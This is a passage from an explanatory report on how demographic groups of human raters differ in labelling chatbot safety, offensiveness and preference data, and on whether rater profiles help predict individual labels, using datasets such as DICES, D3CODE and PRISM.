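Two groups can call the same share of conversations unsafe and still differ in how far their members agree with one another. Researchers have several measures of agreement, and these can rank groups differently. Plurality size is the share of a group that gives its most popular answer, averaged over the items. Krippendorff's alpha compares how often pairs of raters disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

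alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In an invented example with two groups of raters, 90 per cent of group P call every conversation safe. In group Q, 80 per cent call half of the conversations safe, and 80 per cent call the other half unsafe.

| | Plurality size | Pairs that disagree | Expected by chance | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group P | 90% | 18% | 18% | 0 |
| Group Q | 80% | 32% | 50% | 0.36 |

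Group P looks more united when measured by plurality size, but its members agree only because nearly all of them answer "safe" to everything. Group Q's members agree about which conversations are unsafe, and this agreement raises the group's alpha.

In DICES-350, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than raters in other ethnic groups did, as measured by alpha. By plurality size and a related entropy-based measure, White raters agreed the most and multiracial raters the least. Reporting only one group as "the most united" would be a mistake, because the answer depends on the measure.

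A group whose members agree with one another may also agree with everyone else. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a group association index, which divides the agreement within a group by its members' agreement with outsiders. A value of 1 means that members agree with outsiders as much as with one another, and a higher value means that they agree more with one another.

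A permutation test of the index shuffles the profiles among the raters while keeping each rater's labels together. It recalculates the index after every shuffle and counts how often a random group scores as high as the real one. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable here because they assume that labels are independent, but one rater supplies many labels and many raters judge the same item.

Davani and colleagues applied the index to D3CODE. Agreement was low everywhere, with alphas between 0.07 and 0.18. The index was 1.36 for raters in sub-Saharan Africa, 1.31 for those in North America and 1.22 for those in Western Europe. It was 1.00 for the group of mainly East Asian countries, so raters there agreed with outsiders as much as with one another. Among the six clusters of raters with similar moral profiles, the index ranged from 0.75 to 1.46. The cluster with the lowest value was the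 one that agreed least with the questionnaire's moral statements. Its members agreed less with one another about the comments than with outsiders, so their similar questionnaire scores did not reflect a shared view of what is offensive.

The index is a ratio of two small numbers, so a small change in either can change it a lot. An alpha of 0.14 divided by cross-group agreement of 0.10 gives 1.4, and lowering the alpha to 0.12 reduces the index to 1.2. Prabhakaran and colleagues also suggest choosing which attributes to recruit on by comparing the highest group index within each attribute. This favours attributes with many categories, because at least one of eight regions is more likely than one of two genders to have a high index by chance.

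### Combinations of attributes

Ethnicity and gender can matter together even if neither matters much alone. Suppose that women in one ethnic group are stricter than average and the men are more lenient by the same amount, while another group has the reverse pattern. These differences can cancel out when ratings are averaged by ethnicity or by gender. According to Prabhakaran and colleagues, earlier analysis of DICES found that safety labels did not differ substantially by ethnicity or gender alone, but did differ between combinations of the two.

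Splitting the raters this way leaves very small groups. The 104 raters in DICES-350 fall into ten combinations of ethnicity and gender, with about ten people in each, and a share based on ten people has a margin of 31 points. Homan and colleagues used multilevel models to deal with this. Such a model estimates effects for conversations, raters and groups at the same time, and pulls the estimate for a small group towards the overall average. In a simplified version,

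estimate = overall average + n / (n + k) × (group's average − overall average)

where n is the number of raters in the group, and k is larger when individuals vary a lot compared with groups. Suppose that 40 per cent of all raters call a conversation unsafe, 70 per cent of one small group do, and k is 10. With 10 raters in the group, the estimate is 55 per cent. With 50, it is 65 per cent. The model thus believes a surprising result only to the extent that there are enough people behind it.

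Homan and colleagues applied these models to both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and 1,340 conversations. Ethnicity and gender had strong combined effects, particularly for South Asian and East Asian women. Raters of every ethnicity responded to how harmful a conversation was, but South Asian and Indigenous raters were especially sensitive to it. Education had an effect among Indigenous raters that it didn't have in other groups.

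The results for Indigenous raters come from ten people, and splitting them by education leaves even fewer in each group. A multilevel model makes such estimates more conservative, but it doesn't show whether the ten were typical. About half of the raters in DICES-990 lived in India, so a difference between South Asian and other raters may partly be a difference between countries. These results are a good reason to recruit more Indigenous and South Asian raters, but they are weak evidence for tailoring a safety policy to either group.

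### What quality filters remove

The 19 raters whom Aroyo and colleagues removed were unevenly spread across the pool. Subtracting the final rater counts from the original counts gives this breakdown.

| Group | Recruited | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 61 | 14 | 23% |
| Women | 62 | 5 | 8% |
| Black | 29 | 6 | 21% |
| Asian | 26 | 5 | 19% |
| Multiracial | 16 | 3 | 19% |
| White | 30 | 5 | 17% |
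| Latine | 22 | 0 | 0% |

A gap between men and women at least this large would occur by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. More men may have been careless, or some of the removed men may have been sincere raters with unusual opinions, but the counts are not enough to tell which.

The effect of filtering out raters depends on how the filter worked. Aroyo and colleagues say the researchers flagged raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that the researchers also flagged raters who disagreed with the others unusually often, and inspected the flagged raters' answers by hand before removing anyone.

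Speed is a fairly neutral sign of carelessness, but disagreement can reflect a sincere difference between groups. Suppose 90 raters call 20 per cent of conversations unsafe, and ten raters with a different background sincerely call 60 per cent unsafe. A filter that removes the ten raters who disagree most with the rest will probably remove the whole second group. The pool's average then falls from 24 to 20 per cent, and the group difference disappears from the data. The manual check in DICES reduces this danger but doesn't eliminate it, because the checker also has to judge which answers are reasonable.

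A rater may sincerely give identical answers to several questions. Identical answers are stronger evidence of carelessness when the questions cover opposing qualities, as when a rater strongly agrees that a response is both toxic and helpful.

D3CODE used a safer test. Davani and colleagues mixed five plainly inoffensive comments into each rater's 40 and removed anyone who failed even one of them. But they also dropped every answer of "I do not understand this message", which some groups gave more often than others. Women gave it about 5 per cent of the time and men 3 per cent. The rate was 6 per cent in North America, Western Europe and Oceania and 2 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. The native English speakers may have been more willing to say they did not understand, rather than less able to understand.

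A builder can compare raters with others from their own group instead of the whole pool, and show each rater a few items twice, since careless raters are likely to contradict themselves more often than sincere dissenters. Publishing the removed raters' labels with a flag also helps. The public DICES-350 file has a row for each of the 123 raters on every conversation, so other researchers can check whether a result depends on the 19 removals.

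### Responses that differ in values

Even a thousand raters from each group will show no difference if the responses give them nothing to disagree about. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would want it to speak to their faith, and others would want secular comfort. If neither response mentions faith, religious and secular raters will both choose by length or warmth. Their labels will look alike, and a developer might wrongly conclude that religion doesn't affect which responses people prefer.

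Chatbots often produce such one-sided pairs. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 21 language models with the preferences of 15,000 people from nationally representative samples in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations or help with writing, and each person saw 20 of them in their own language.

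Each prompt came with four responses. One was the ordinary answer of a Llama model. The researchers had edited the other three so that two represented opposite values and the third was balanced. Most of the prompts used one of two contrasts that come from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study:

- traditional values, which stress religion and established beliefs, against secular-rational ones, which stress reason and social change
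- survival values, which stress economic and physical security, against self-expression, which stresses individual autonomy

On the first contrast, a secular choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5 and a traditional one 0. A person who picked three secular responses, two balanced and one traditional scored 4/6, or 0.67. People's scores in all five countries were spread widely around the middle. The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and GPT-4o scored each answer on the same scale by comparing it with the balanced response. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell in the secular, self-expressive corner.

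Zhang and colleagues' headline figure is that the models' English answers matched 41 per cent of human preference scores. They took the models' lowest score on each of the two contrasts and counted the people who scored at or above both. The other 59 per cent were more traditional or more concerned with survival than any of the 21 models. The figure does not mean that people liked 41 per cent of the models' answers.

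Some of the spread among people is noise. If the prompts were evenly divided between the two contrasts, each person's score on a contrast came from about seven choices, and someone picking at random could easily score 0.35 or 0.65. The models' scores came from many more answers, so chance affected them less. This noise can't explain why the models all lean the same way.

Adding more models doesn't do much to capture disagreement between people. Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked models for advice on personal dilemmas. On dilemmas that split people evenly, ten models still agreed with one another at least 83 per cent of the time on average.

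### How Community Alignment generates its responses

Builders usually generate responses by asking a model the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Zhang and colleagues found that these responses differed in wording far more often than in values. On average, only 15 per cent of four-response sets included at least one traditional answer, and 30 per cent included at least one survival-oriented answer. Increasing the randomness did not reliably produce a wider range of values.

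Their alternative is to have one model write all four responses together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". Because the earlier responses are in its context, the model can avoid repeating them. This makes the responses negatively correlated, meaning that one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 per cent, and the share with a survival-oriented one to 53 per cent, although the instruction mentions neither.

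The measured gap between two groups of raters can depend heavily on how often they are offered a response they disagree about. Suppose that two groups differ by 60 points when a set includes a traditional response and otherwise choose alike. The average gap is 9 points if 15 per cent of sets include one, and 36 points if 60 per cent do. Since the number of raters needed to detect a gap falls with the square of its size, the larger gap requires about a sixteenth as many. Rewriting one instruction so that more sets include a traditional response could therefore save more money than changing how raters are recruited.

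Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach models each of the four values using responses generated in the usual way, including those in PRISM. Four standard training methods had little success with these responses, but all four did better with responses generated by the new method.

The Community Alignment dataset, which is separate from the survey of 15,000 people, uses this method. It contains 233,319 comparisons from raters in the same five countries, and 44 per cent of the labels come with a written explanation. More than 2,500 of its response sets have labels from at least ten people each. Ten raters are too few to compare groups on one set, so an analyst has to pool similar sets.

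Deliberately varied responses show which values divide people, but they exaggerate how often people would disagree in ordinary use. The same is true of DICES, whose conversations were attempts to provoke the chatbot, and of D3CODE, whose comments were mostly ones that earlier raters had disagreed about. A developer who wants to know how often users of a real product will disagree about its responses also needs a sample of ordinary conversations.

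### Topics and rankings in PRISM

PRISM's raters wrote their own prompts, so groups could differ both in what they asked and in which answers they liked. Kirk and colleagues tested whether raters' attributes predicted whether they chose each of 22 topics. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men. Older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. Black raters discussed climate change less than White raters. Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

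Of the tested links, 11 per cent were significant, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. So identity does influence what people ask, but most of the links were too weak to detect. People with different backgrounds also often wrote similar prompts. When the researchers grouped nearly identical prompts, 84 per cent of the groups were at least as diverse as a random selection of raters.

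The ranking of PRISM's 21 models also changed with the raters' location. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among US raters, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small Mistral model was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be noise, because the top ten models were hard to tell apart.

Raters' free choice of topics, already a weakness of PRISM's welfare experiment, also complicates these rankings. In an invented example, everyone gives model A 80 points for travel advice and 60 for politics, and model B 70 for both. Women ask about travel 80 per cent of the time and men 30 per cent, and all their other questions are about politics. Model A then averages 76 points among women and 66 among men, so women rank it above model B and men rank it below, even though both groups score each topic identically.

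| | Travel | Politics | Women's average | Men's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 76 | 66 |
| Model B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If women and men ask about different topics, women can appear to prefer model A and men model B, even though a man and a woman who asked the same question would give the same scores. This is called confounding, because the effect of the topic gets mixed up with the effect of gender. It is a risk in PRISM, where some models did much better in conversations about controversial subjects and others did much better in conversations with no set theme.

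Kirk and colleagues reduced the effect of topic choice by using a subset of raters with equal numbers of each type of conversation, though subjects could still differ within each type. A stricter method is to compare people who asked the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious raters had asked versions of "Does God exist?" Preferences still differed on such matched prompts, so topic choice can't explain all of the differences. Fourteen people are too few to estimate how much religious and non-religious raters differ.

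Giving all raters the same prompts prevents differences in what they ask about from confounding the comparison, but those differences can be real. If women ask a chatbot about travel more often and model A is better at travel questions, model A may serve them better in practice. Raters could therefore write some prompts themselves and take others from a shared list.

### Regions and moral concerns in D3CODE

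D3CODE's raters all judged comments from the same collection. Their average offensiveness ratings differed significantly between 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Raters in the Arab countries gave the highest average, 1.19, on a scale that apparently runs from 0 to 4. Latin America followed with 1.13, while Oceania and the mainly East Asian group both averaged 0.80. The differences remained after Davani and colleagues adjusted for age, gender or social status. Giving raters a definition of extremely offensive language reduced the differences but did not remove them.

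These averages are easy to overinterpret. The largest gap, 0.39 points, is less than a third of the spread among individual scores, and country and region together account for under 4 per cent of the total variation. With 4,309 raters, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Some of the differences may also come from who joined the pool. Chinese raters reported unusually little offence, and more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, compared with less than half of the raters in every other country. The regional differences remained without the Chinese raters.

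The researchers also tested whether moral concerns explain part of the regional gap. Regions differed in their average scores on all six foundations of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, but only care and purity had a significant mediating effect, meaning that part of the regional difference in offensiveness was associated with differences in those two scores. The effects were small, about 0.03 and 0.01 points, and they don't prove that moral concerns cause the labels, since an upbringing that makes someone quick to take offence could also raise their care score.

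Raters from different regions disagreed most about comments that mention a gender, sexual orientation or religion. They disagreed significantly less about comments that Davani and colleagues had picked because earlier raters were divided over them. This fits the idea that groups of raters differ mainly over content about social groups. But regional comparisons on individual comments are unreliable, because some comments had only three raters per region. If 60 per cent of people in each of two regions find a comment offensive, the majority view among three raters from each will differ about 46 per cent of the time.

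### From attitudes to toxicity

Earlier research on toxic language also found that differences between groups of raters depend on the subject. Homan and colleagues note that in Sap and colleagues' study, rater characteristics were less closely linked to judgements of vulgar posts, or posts in African American English, than to judgements of anti-Black posts.

In a 2021 study, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people rate more than 48,000 social media posts. LGBTQ+ raters were more likely than others to call a post toxic. People who often saw others being targeted were less likely to, perhaps because they had grown used to it. So two people who have both had a lot of contact with abuse can judge toxicity differently, and an attribute such as age or country would not reveal that difference. With only five ratings per post, the study could show average tendencies but not how groups split over a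 particular post.

### Seventy comparisons at once

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) applied several of these lessons to chatbot responses in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each of their 1,095 raters judged five responses from a pool of 1,761, all to prompts about gender. To get varied responses, the researchers used a model without safety training and told it to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Raters scored each response for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness.

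On average, only about three people rated each response, so the study compares groups across the whole pool. These are the seven differences that were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. An odds ratio above 1 means the group was more likely than the comparison group to give a higher rating.

| Group and comparison | Quality rated | Odds ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 0.002 |
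| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | below 0.001 |
| Aged 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | below 0.001 |
| Black, compared with White | Sensitivity | 1.58 | below 0.001 |
| Black, compared with White | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 0.001 |
| Conservative, compared with liberal | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 0.006 |
| Conservative, compared with liberal | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 0.010 |

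Ali and colleagues describe the first result as men rating responses "18% less toxic". The 18% is a reduction in odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 50 per cent of women agree that a response is toxic, an odds ratio of 0.82 implies that about 45 per cent of men do.

The study tested 14 demographic differences for each of the five qualities, 70 in all. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real difference. At the 5 per cent level, 70 tests would produce three or four "significant" results on average even if the groups were identical. The seven significant results exceed that number, but some could easily be false positives.

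The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is a common remedy. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that depends on its rank:

limit = 0.05 × rank / number of tests

The analyst finds the last p-value that is within its limit, and keeps that result and all those above it. This keeps the expected share of false findings among the accepted ones to 5 per cent. In this study, the fifth-smallest p-value is 0.002, which is within its limit of 0.0036. The sixth is 0.006 and the seventh is 0.010, which exceed their limits of 0.0043 and 0.005. The differences by gender, age and ethnicity remain significant, but the two political ones do not. The evidence that conservatives and liberals differ is therefore weaker than the table suggests, though they may still differ.

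Comparing groups on more items produces more false alarms. An analyst who compares Black and White raters on each of DICES-350's conversations runs 350 tests and, at a 5% significance threshold, should expect 17 or 18 false alarms even if the groups don't differ. Homan and colleagues chose the lynching conversation as an illustration, and its gap would probably not survive a correction for 350 tests. It is still more credible than a gap of the same size on an arbitrary conversation, because there is an obvious historical reason to expect it. A dataset builder can make such reasoning convincing by writing down the expected differences before looking at the labels.

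### A study in which groups looked alike

Taubenfeld and colleagues found hardly any differences between groups of raters. They had 550 people judge 2,262 personal dilemmas, with ten raters for each. In every dilemma, one of two actions expressed a trait such as empathy or assertiveness, and raters said which action was preferable overall. The researchers then calculated how often each group supported the action that expressed the trait.

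| Trait | Women | Men | England | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 50% | 46% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% |

The age groups also chose similarly, though people under 35 chose the empathetic action 47 per cent of the time, compared with 41 or 42 per cent in the older groups. The researchers concluded that support was consistent across the groups they recorded.

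This is evidence that demographics don't always matter. The raters gave about 23,000 labels on everyday dilemmas, and a developer who recorded only their gender would have learned almost nothing from it. But the figures are averages over hundreds of dilemmas, and averages can hide differences that cancel out. If women chose the empathetic action in 70 per cent of family dilemmas and 30 per cent of work dilemmas, and men did the reverse, both would average 50 per cent. Ruling this out would require comparing groups by type of dilemma, since ten raters are too few to compare groups on a single dilemma.

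The pool was also fairly uniform, with most raters in the US and UK. The table compares them by nationality, age and gender, but not by religion, politics or ethnicity. The dilemmas were about questions such as whether to book a cheap trip before checking one's savings, which don't set these groups against each other.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. In Ali and colleagues' study, men and women differed when judging toxicity and stereotypes in responses about gender, but not when judging the helpfulness of the same responses. The clearest gaps in the other studies also tend to involve subjects that affect one group more than another, such as lynching or religion. A developer can't assume that a difference on one subject will appear on another. A developer who reports no difference should give the size of the gap and its margin of error for each subject separately.

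## Testing whether a profile predicts a rater's labels

Two groups of raters can differ clearly on average even though their members are hard to tell apart. A developer who conditions a reward model on profiles needs them to help predict individual raters' choices, and a significant group difference doesn't show that profiles can do this. The developer can test it by training one model with the profiles and another without them, then comparing their predictions on labels that neither was trained on.

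### From group averages to individuals

The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from labelling. White raters may be more likely on average to call African American English toxic, but that doesn't mean every white rater is more likely to do so.

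Suppose 100 religious and 100 secular raters compare two responses, and 70 of the religious raters and 55 of the secular ones prefer A. Someone who knows nothing about the raters should guess that each one prefers A, and will be right for 125 of the 200. Knowing which raters are religious wouldn't change any of these guesses, despite the 15-point gap between the groups, because most people in both groups prefer A.

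If the shares were 60 and 45 per cent, the gap would be the same size, but the best guess for secular raters would switch to B.

| Prefer A (religious, secular) | Accuracy without religion | Accuracy with religion | Loss without religion | Loss with religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, 55% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.662 | 0.650 |
| 60%, 45% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 0.692 | 0.681 |

The loss is the one used in reward-model training, averaged over the raters. It falls by about 0.01 in both cases, so it is steadier than accuracy as a measure of how much religion helps predict labels. Knowing every rater's religion removes less than 2 per cent of the loss, and the rest comes from differences within the two groups.

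### Known raters and held-out raters

To run the test on real data, a builder trains each model on some of the labels and measures how well it predicts the rest. The builder can choose which labels to hold back in two ways, and each tests something different.

In a split by item, the builder holds back every label on certain texts. The raters who gave those labels also judged other texts in the training data, so the test measures how well a model predicts a familiar rater's judgement of a new text. In a split by rater, the builder holds back every label from certain people, so the profile is the model's only information about them.

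Splitting the data by item can make a profile look much more informative than it is. Suppose a pool contains only one man over 70 with a doctorate, and he finds nearly everything offensive. A model trained on some of his labels can learn to associate that profile with strict judgements, and it will then predict his other labels well. It does so because the profile identifies him, so it has learned his habits and nothing about older men with doctorates in general. It will also predict strict labels for the next man with the same profile, who may be very lenient.

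Two comparisons help detect this. The builder can replace each profile with an arbitrary identifier, such as "rater 72", to measure how much predictions improve just from grouping labels by rater. The builder can also shuffle the profiles, so that each rater gets someone else's. If the wrong profiles improve predictions as much as the right ones, the improvement doesn't come from the profiles' content.

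Which split to trust depends on the product. Holding out raters matches the case where an assistant serves a new user and has only their completed form. If the assistant has a long record of the user's choices, the split by item is a closer match, but the assistant can learn from those choices directly and may not need the form.

### What models learn from demographics

In a 2023 study, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues took 111,780 toxicity labels by 5,002 American raters from Kumar and colleagues' 2021 dataset and split them by item. They started with a model that had a shared text encoder and a separate output layer for each rater. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that all women's labels, for example, passed through the same layer. In a third version, they assigned raters to groups at random.

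The three versions did about equally well. For labels by men, the macro-averaged F1 scores were 68.0 without groups, 67.7 with gender groups and 67.6 with random groups. For labels by women, they were 62.2, 62.3 and 62.4. No difference was significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and macro-averaging gives rare labels as much weight as common ones.

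This study was a hard test of whether demographics help predict labels, because the starting model had already learned from each rater's own labels. It also used one attribute at a time, so it would miss patterns specific to a combination of attributes, such as older women without a degree.

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, dealt with both limits. They combined five datasets containing 147,297 labels by 2,614 raters, all of whom lived in the US, and used age, gender, race and education together. They also ran both kinds of split. These were the numbers of raters in the split by rater, which also set some people aside for tuning the models:

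| Task | Labels per rater | Raters in training | Held-out raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimacy of tweets | 48 | 182 | 53 |
| Offensiveness of Reddit comments | 50 | 183 | 53 |
| Politeness of emails | 50 | 354 | 102 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 350 | 86 | 25 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 41 | 1,036 | 297 |

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B with the kind of output layer that reward models use. Each version's input was the text alone, the text with the rater's four attributes, the text with an identifier, or all three. They trained each version 30 times with different random seeds, which let them detect small differences.

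With known raters, the attributes improved predictions on all five tasks, but the identifier improved them much more. Adding the attributes to the identifier made no substantial difference. With held-out raters, neither the attributes nor the identifier did noticeably better than the text alone. That was inevitable for the identifier, since the model had not seen a new rater's number in training. But the attributes should have helped if people of the same age, gender, race and education labeled texts similarly.

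To find out how the attributes affected predictions for known raters, the researchers compared raters whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data with raters who had one of the most common combinations, such as the 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with a college degree in the intimacy dataset. The largest gains came from raters with unique combinations, and there was no consistent or substantial gain for the rest. This is what one would expect if the model used the profile to identify individual raters.

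Another possible explanation the researchers mention is that people with rare profiles may have had experiences that influence their labels more strongly. Testing on the held-out raters can't settle this, because a model can't learn the effect of a rare combination from people who don't have it. A builder could test it by recruiting 20 or 30 people with the same rare profile and checking whether they give similar labels.

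Some of the datasets may also have had too few raters. DICES-350 supplied about 30,000 training labels from only 86 people, which is very few for learning how four attributes combine. The sentiment data had 12 times as many raters in training and gave the same result, so a shortage of raters is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Identifiers also improved predictions of how raters would divide over a text. On texts with a lot of disagreement, the models given identifiers came closest to the actual spread of ratings. An identifier alone can provide much of the benefit of telling raters apart, as long as the same raters keep supplying labels.

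### Measuring what a profile adds

Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, measured the benefit of rater information by how much it lowers the loss:

usable information = loss without rater information − loss with it

The researchers train a separate copy of the same model for each kind of information and compute both losses on held-out raters. The measure counts only "usable" information, so it leaves out any clue in a profile that the model is too weak to exploit.

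The researchers compared demographics, a sample of the rater's past labels, and an inferred value description. The last of these, which they call a "value profile", is a short text about the rater's values that a language model writes after reading the same past labels. Here is an invented set of results:

| Information about the rater | Held-out loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | – |
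| Demographics | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Inferred value description | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Past labels | 0.76 | 0.14 |

The description preserves 0.10 / 0.14, or 71 per cent, of the usable information in the past labels. That percentage doesn't measure how good the predictions are. In this example, even the full set of past labels improves them only modestly. A loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 per cent for the rater's actual answer, 0.80 to about 45 per cent, and 0.76 to about 47 per cent.

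In the real experiments, half of the raters in each dataset supplied training data and the other half were held out. Some of each held-out rater's labels served as the record of past behaviour. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the descriptions, and a fine-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters predicted the held-out raters' remaining labels.

The descriptions preserved more than 70 per cent of the usable information in past labels on all four large datasets, which covered US political and social opinions, hate speech, chatbot safety and moral judgements. In the moral dataset, the researchers used written values, rights and duties as raters instead of people. That dataset also had no demographics, which leaves three large datasets for comparing the descriptions with demographics.

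Demographics improved predictions by a small, statistically insignificant amount for hate speech and chatbot safety. The exception was OpinionQA, a set of survey answers from about 10,000 Americans, where demographics helped more than the inferred descriptions. Its profiles included political affiliation, which strongly predicts answers to political questions. Party support is closer to an opinion than to a fact like age, so in that sense the exception supports asking about attitudes.

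Sorensen and colleagues also sorted raters into clusters, assigning each person to whichever of a few descriptions best predicted their past labels. For the DICES-990 chatbot safety data, just two clusters preserved 60 per cent of the usable information. One cluster's description included a "high tolerance for offensive language" and the other's included a strong reaction to negativity. With four clusters, each drew almost evenly from the demographic groups. In the opinion survey, one cluster consisted mostly of liberals and another almost entirely of conservatives. DICES raters therefore seem to differ mainly in how strict they are, which their demographics do not predict.

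The researchers also used PRISM, but the results were noisy. It provided only about 8,000 choices, one from the opening turn of each conversation. The researchers paired each rater's chosen response with the next-highest-rated one, which was often the hardest for the rater to tell apart from it.

These results don't show that raters' own statements would predict labels as well. The model that wrote the descriptions had seen how each person labelled similar items. A line such as "high tolerance for offensive language" is close to a summary of someone's toxicity labels, so it predicts more of them, as expected. A statement such as "I value honesty and family", written before the rater sees any item, isn't based on any labels. The researchers mention that people could write their own descriptions, which they suggest may be better for privacy, but they tested only descriptions inferred from labels.

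### Stated values and preferences as predictors

Chen and colleagues tested PRISM's self-reports more directly. They divided the 1,307 raters who had held at least four conversations and given different scores to some responses into ten groups. They trained a model on nine groups, predicted how raters in the tenth would order the responses, and repeated this until every group had been tested. Their starting model used features of the responses, such as length and relevance, and treated all raters alike. It ordered 65.8 per cent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They then added one kind of information at a time.

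| Information added | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| Survey sliders on what matters in an AI | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| The rater's written instructions for an AI | +0.06 | −0.01 to 0.13 |
| Comments after the rater's other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| A better pooled model, with no rater information | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

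The comments were the most useful self-report, but adding them corrected the prediction for only about one pair in 800. Switching to a more flexible model for all raters corrected about nine times as many. Adding demographics made predictions worse, probably because the model learned chance patterns among the training raters that didn't hold for other raters.

The sliders predicted the level of a rater's scores slightly better when the researchers combined them with each chatbot's reputation among other raters. But the predicted order of the responses hardly changed, and a reward model trained on pairs learns only from that order.

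These results may underestimate what written self-reports can offer. The researchers used a program to measure how similar in meaning each response was to the instructions. This works badly for many instructions. For example, someone who tells an AI to be brief doesn't want a response about brevity. The closest thing to a test of PRISM's self-descriptions has the same problem. When raters compared two responses from the same chatbot, a response's similarity to the rater's description of their own values made almost no difference to its score (−0.01 points for each standard deviation, compared with 1.84 for length). A language model fine-tuned to use the descriptions might predict scores better.

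There may not be much more to find, though. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues found that even adapting a model to each rater's own past labels brought only marginal gains over training on everyone's labels. A paragraph of self-description is unlikely to predict a rater's choices better than their past labels do.

Raters' attitudes to the subject they are labelling ought to have a better chance of predicting their labels. In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) had 43 crowd workers in the UK judge whether social media posts were sexist or misogynistic. The workers also completed short questionnaires measuring authoritarianism, social dominance (approval of hierarchies between groups) and hostile neosexism, which includes the belief that feminism unfairly disadvantages men.

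The odds of calling a post sexist were about a fifth as high for raters with high neosexism scores as for raters with moderate scores. High social dominance scores had a similar effect, and high authoritarianism scores had the opposite effect. All three results remained significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.039), but the difference between men and women did not (p = 0.073).

There were too few raters to conclude that attitudes matter and gender doesn't. The two p-values are not far apart, and the estimated gender effect was large, with men's odds of calling a post sexist about three times women's. The neosexism effect is also very uncertain, since its odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.70. The raters with the highest authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from the moderate ones, which is odd if authoritarianism drives the labels.

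Jiang and colleagues then fine-tuned four language models to predict each rater's labels. Some versions also received a description of the rater, either a brief summary or all of their questionnaire answers. The table gives macro-averaged F1 scores.

| Model | No description | Brief description | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 | 63.8 | 65.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 2 | 51.9 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama 3 | 50.3 | 43.4 | 51.7 |
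| Mistral | 59.2 | 52.6 | 41.0 |

The brief description helped one model and hurt three, while the full answers helped three slightly and hurt Mistral badly. When the researchers added two worked examples to the prompt, Mistral scored 67.4 with the brief description and 41.1 without it. Differences this large suggest that the wording and length of the prompt affected the models more than the content of the profiles did. The descriptions also mixed demographics with attitudes, so we can't tell from the scores which of them helped. The researchers split the data by item, with labels from a single pool of 43 people, so a model could easily have used a detailed description just to identify the rater.

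### Studies in which profiles helped

Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, report much larger gains. They used Kumar and colleagues' data to predict how offensive each rater would find a comment, on a scale from 0 to 4. They wrote each rater's profile in ordinary sentences and put it before the comment. The profiles included demographics and survey answers about which online media the rater used, whether they had seen or been the target of toxic comments, and whether they thought such comments were a problem.

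| Added to the comment | Average error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.88 |
| Identifier | 0.92 |
| Demographics | 0.79 |
| Survey answers | 0.79 |
| Demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| Demographics, survey answers and identifier | 0.74 |

Demographics and survey answers together reduced the error by 22 per cent. Three items (race, social media use and whether the rater thinks toxic posts are a problem) did as well as the full set of demographics, which suggests that a builder could use a short questionnaire.

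These figures call for caution because the researchers appear to have split the data by comment, with about nine-tenths of the comments in training. Raters labelled around 20 comments each, so nearly every rater in the test set would also have had labels in the training data. The profiles were also detailed enough to identify most raters, since fewer than 9 per cent of the distinct sets of answers were shared by more than one person.

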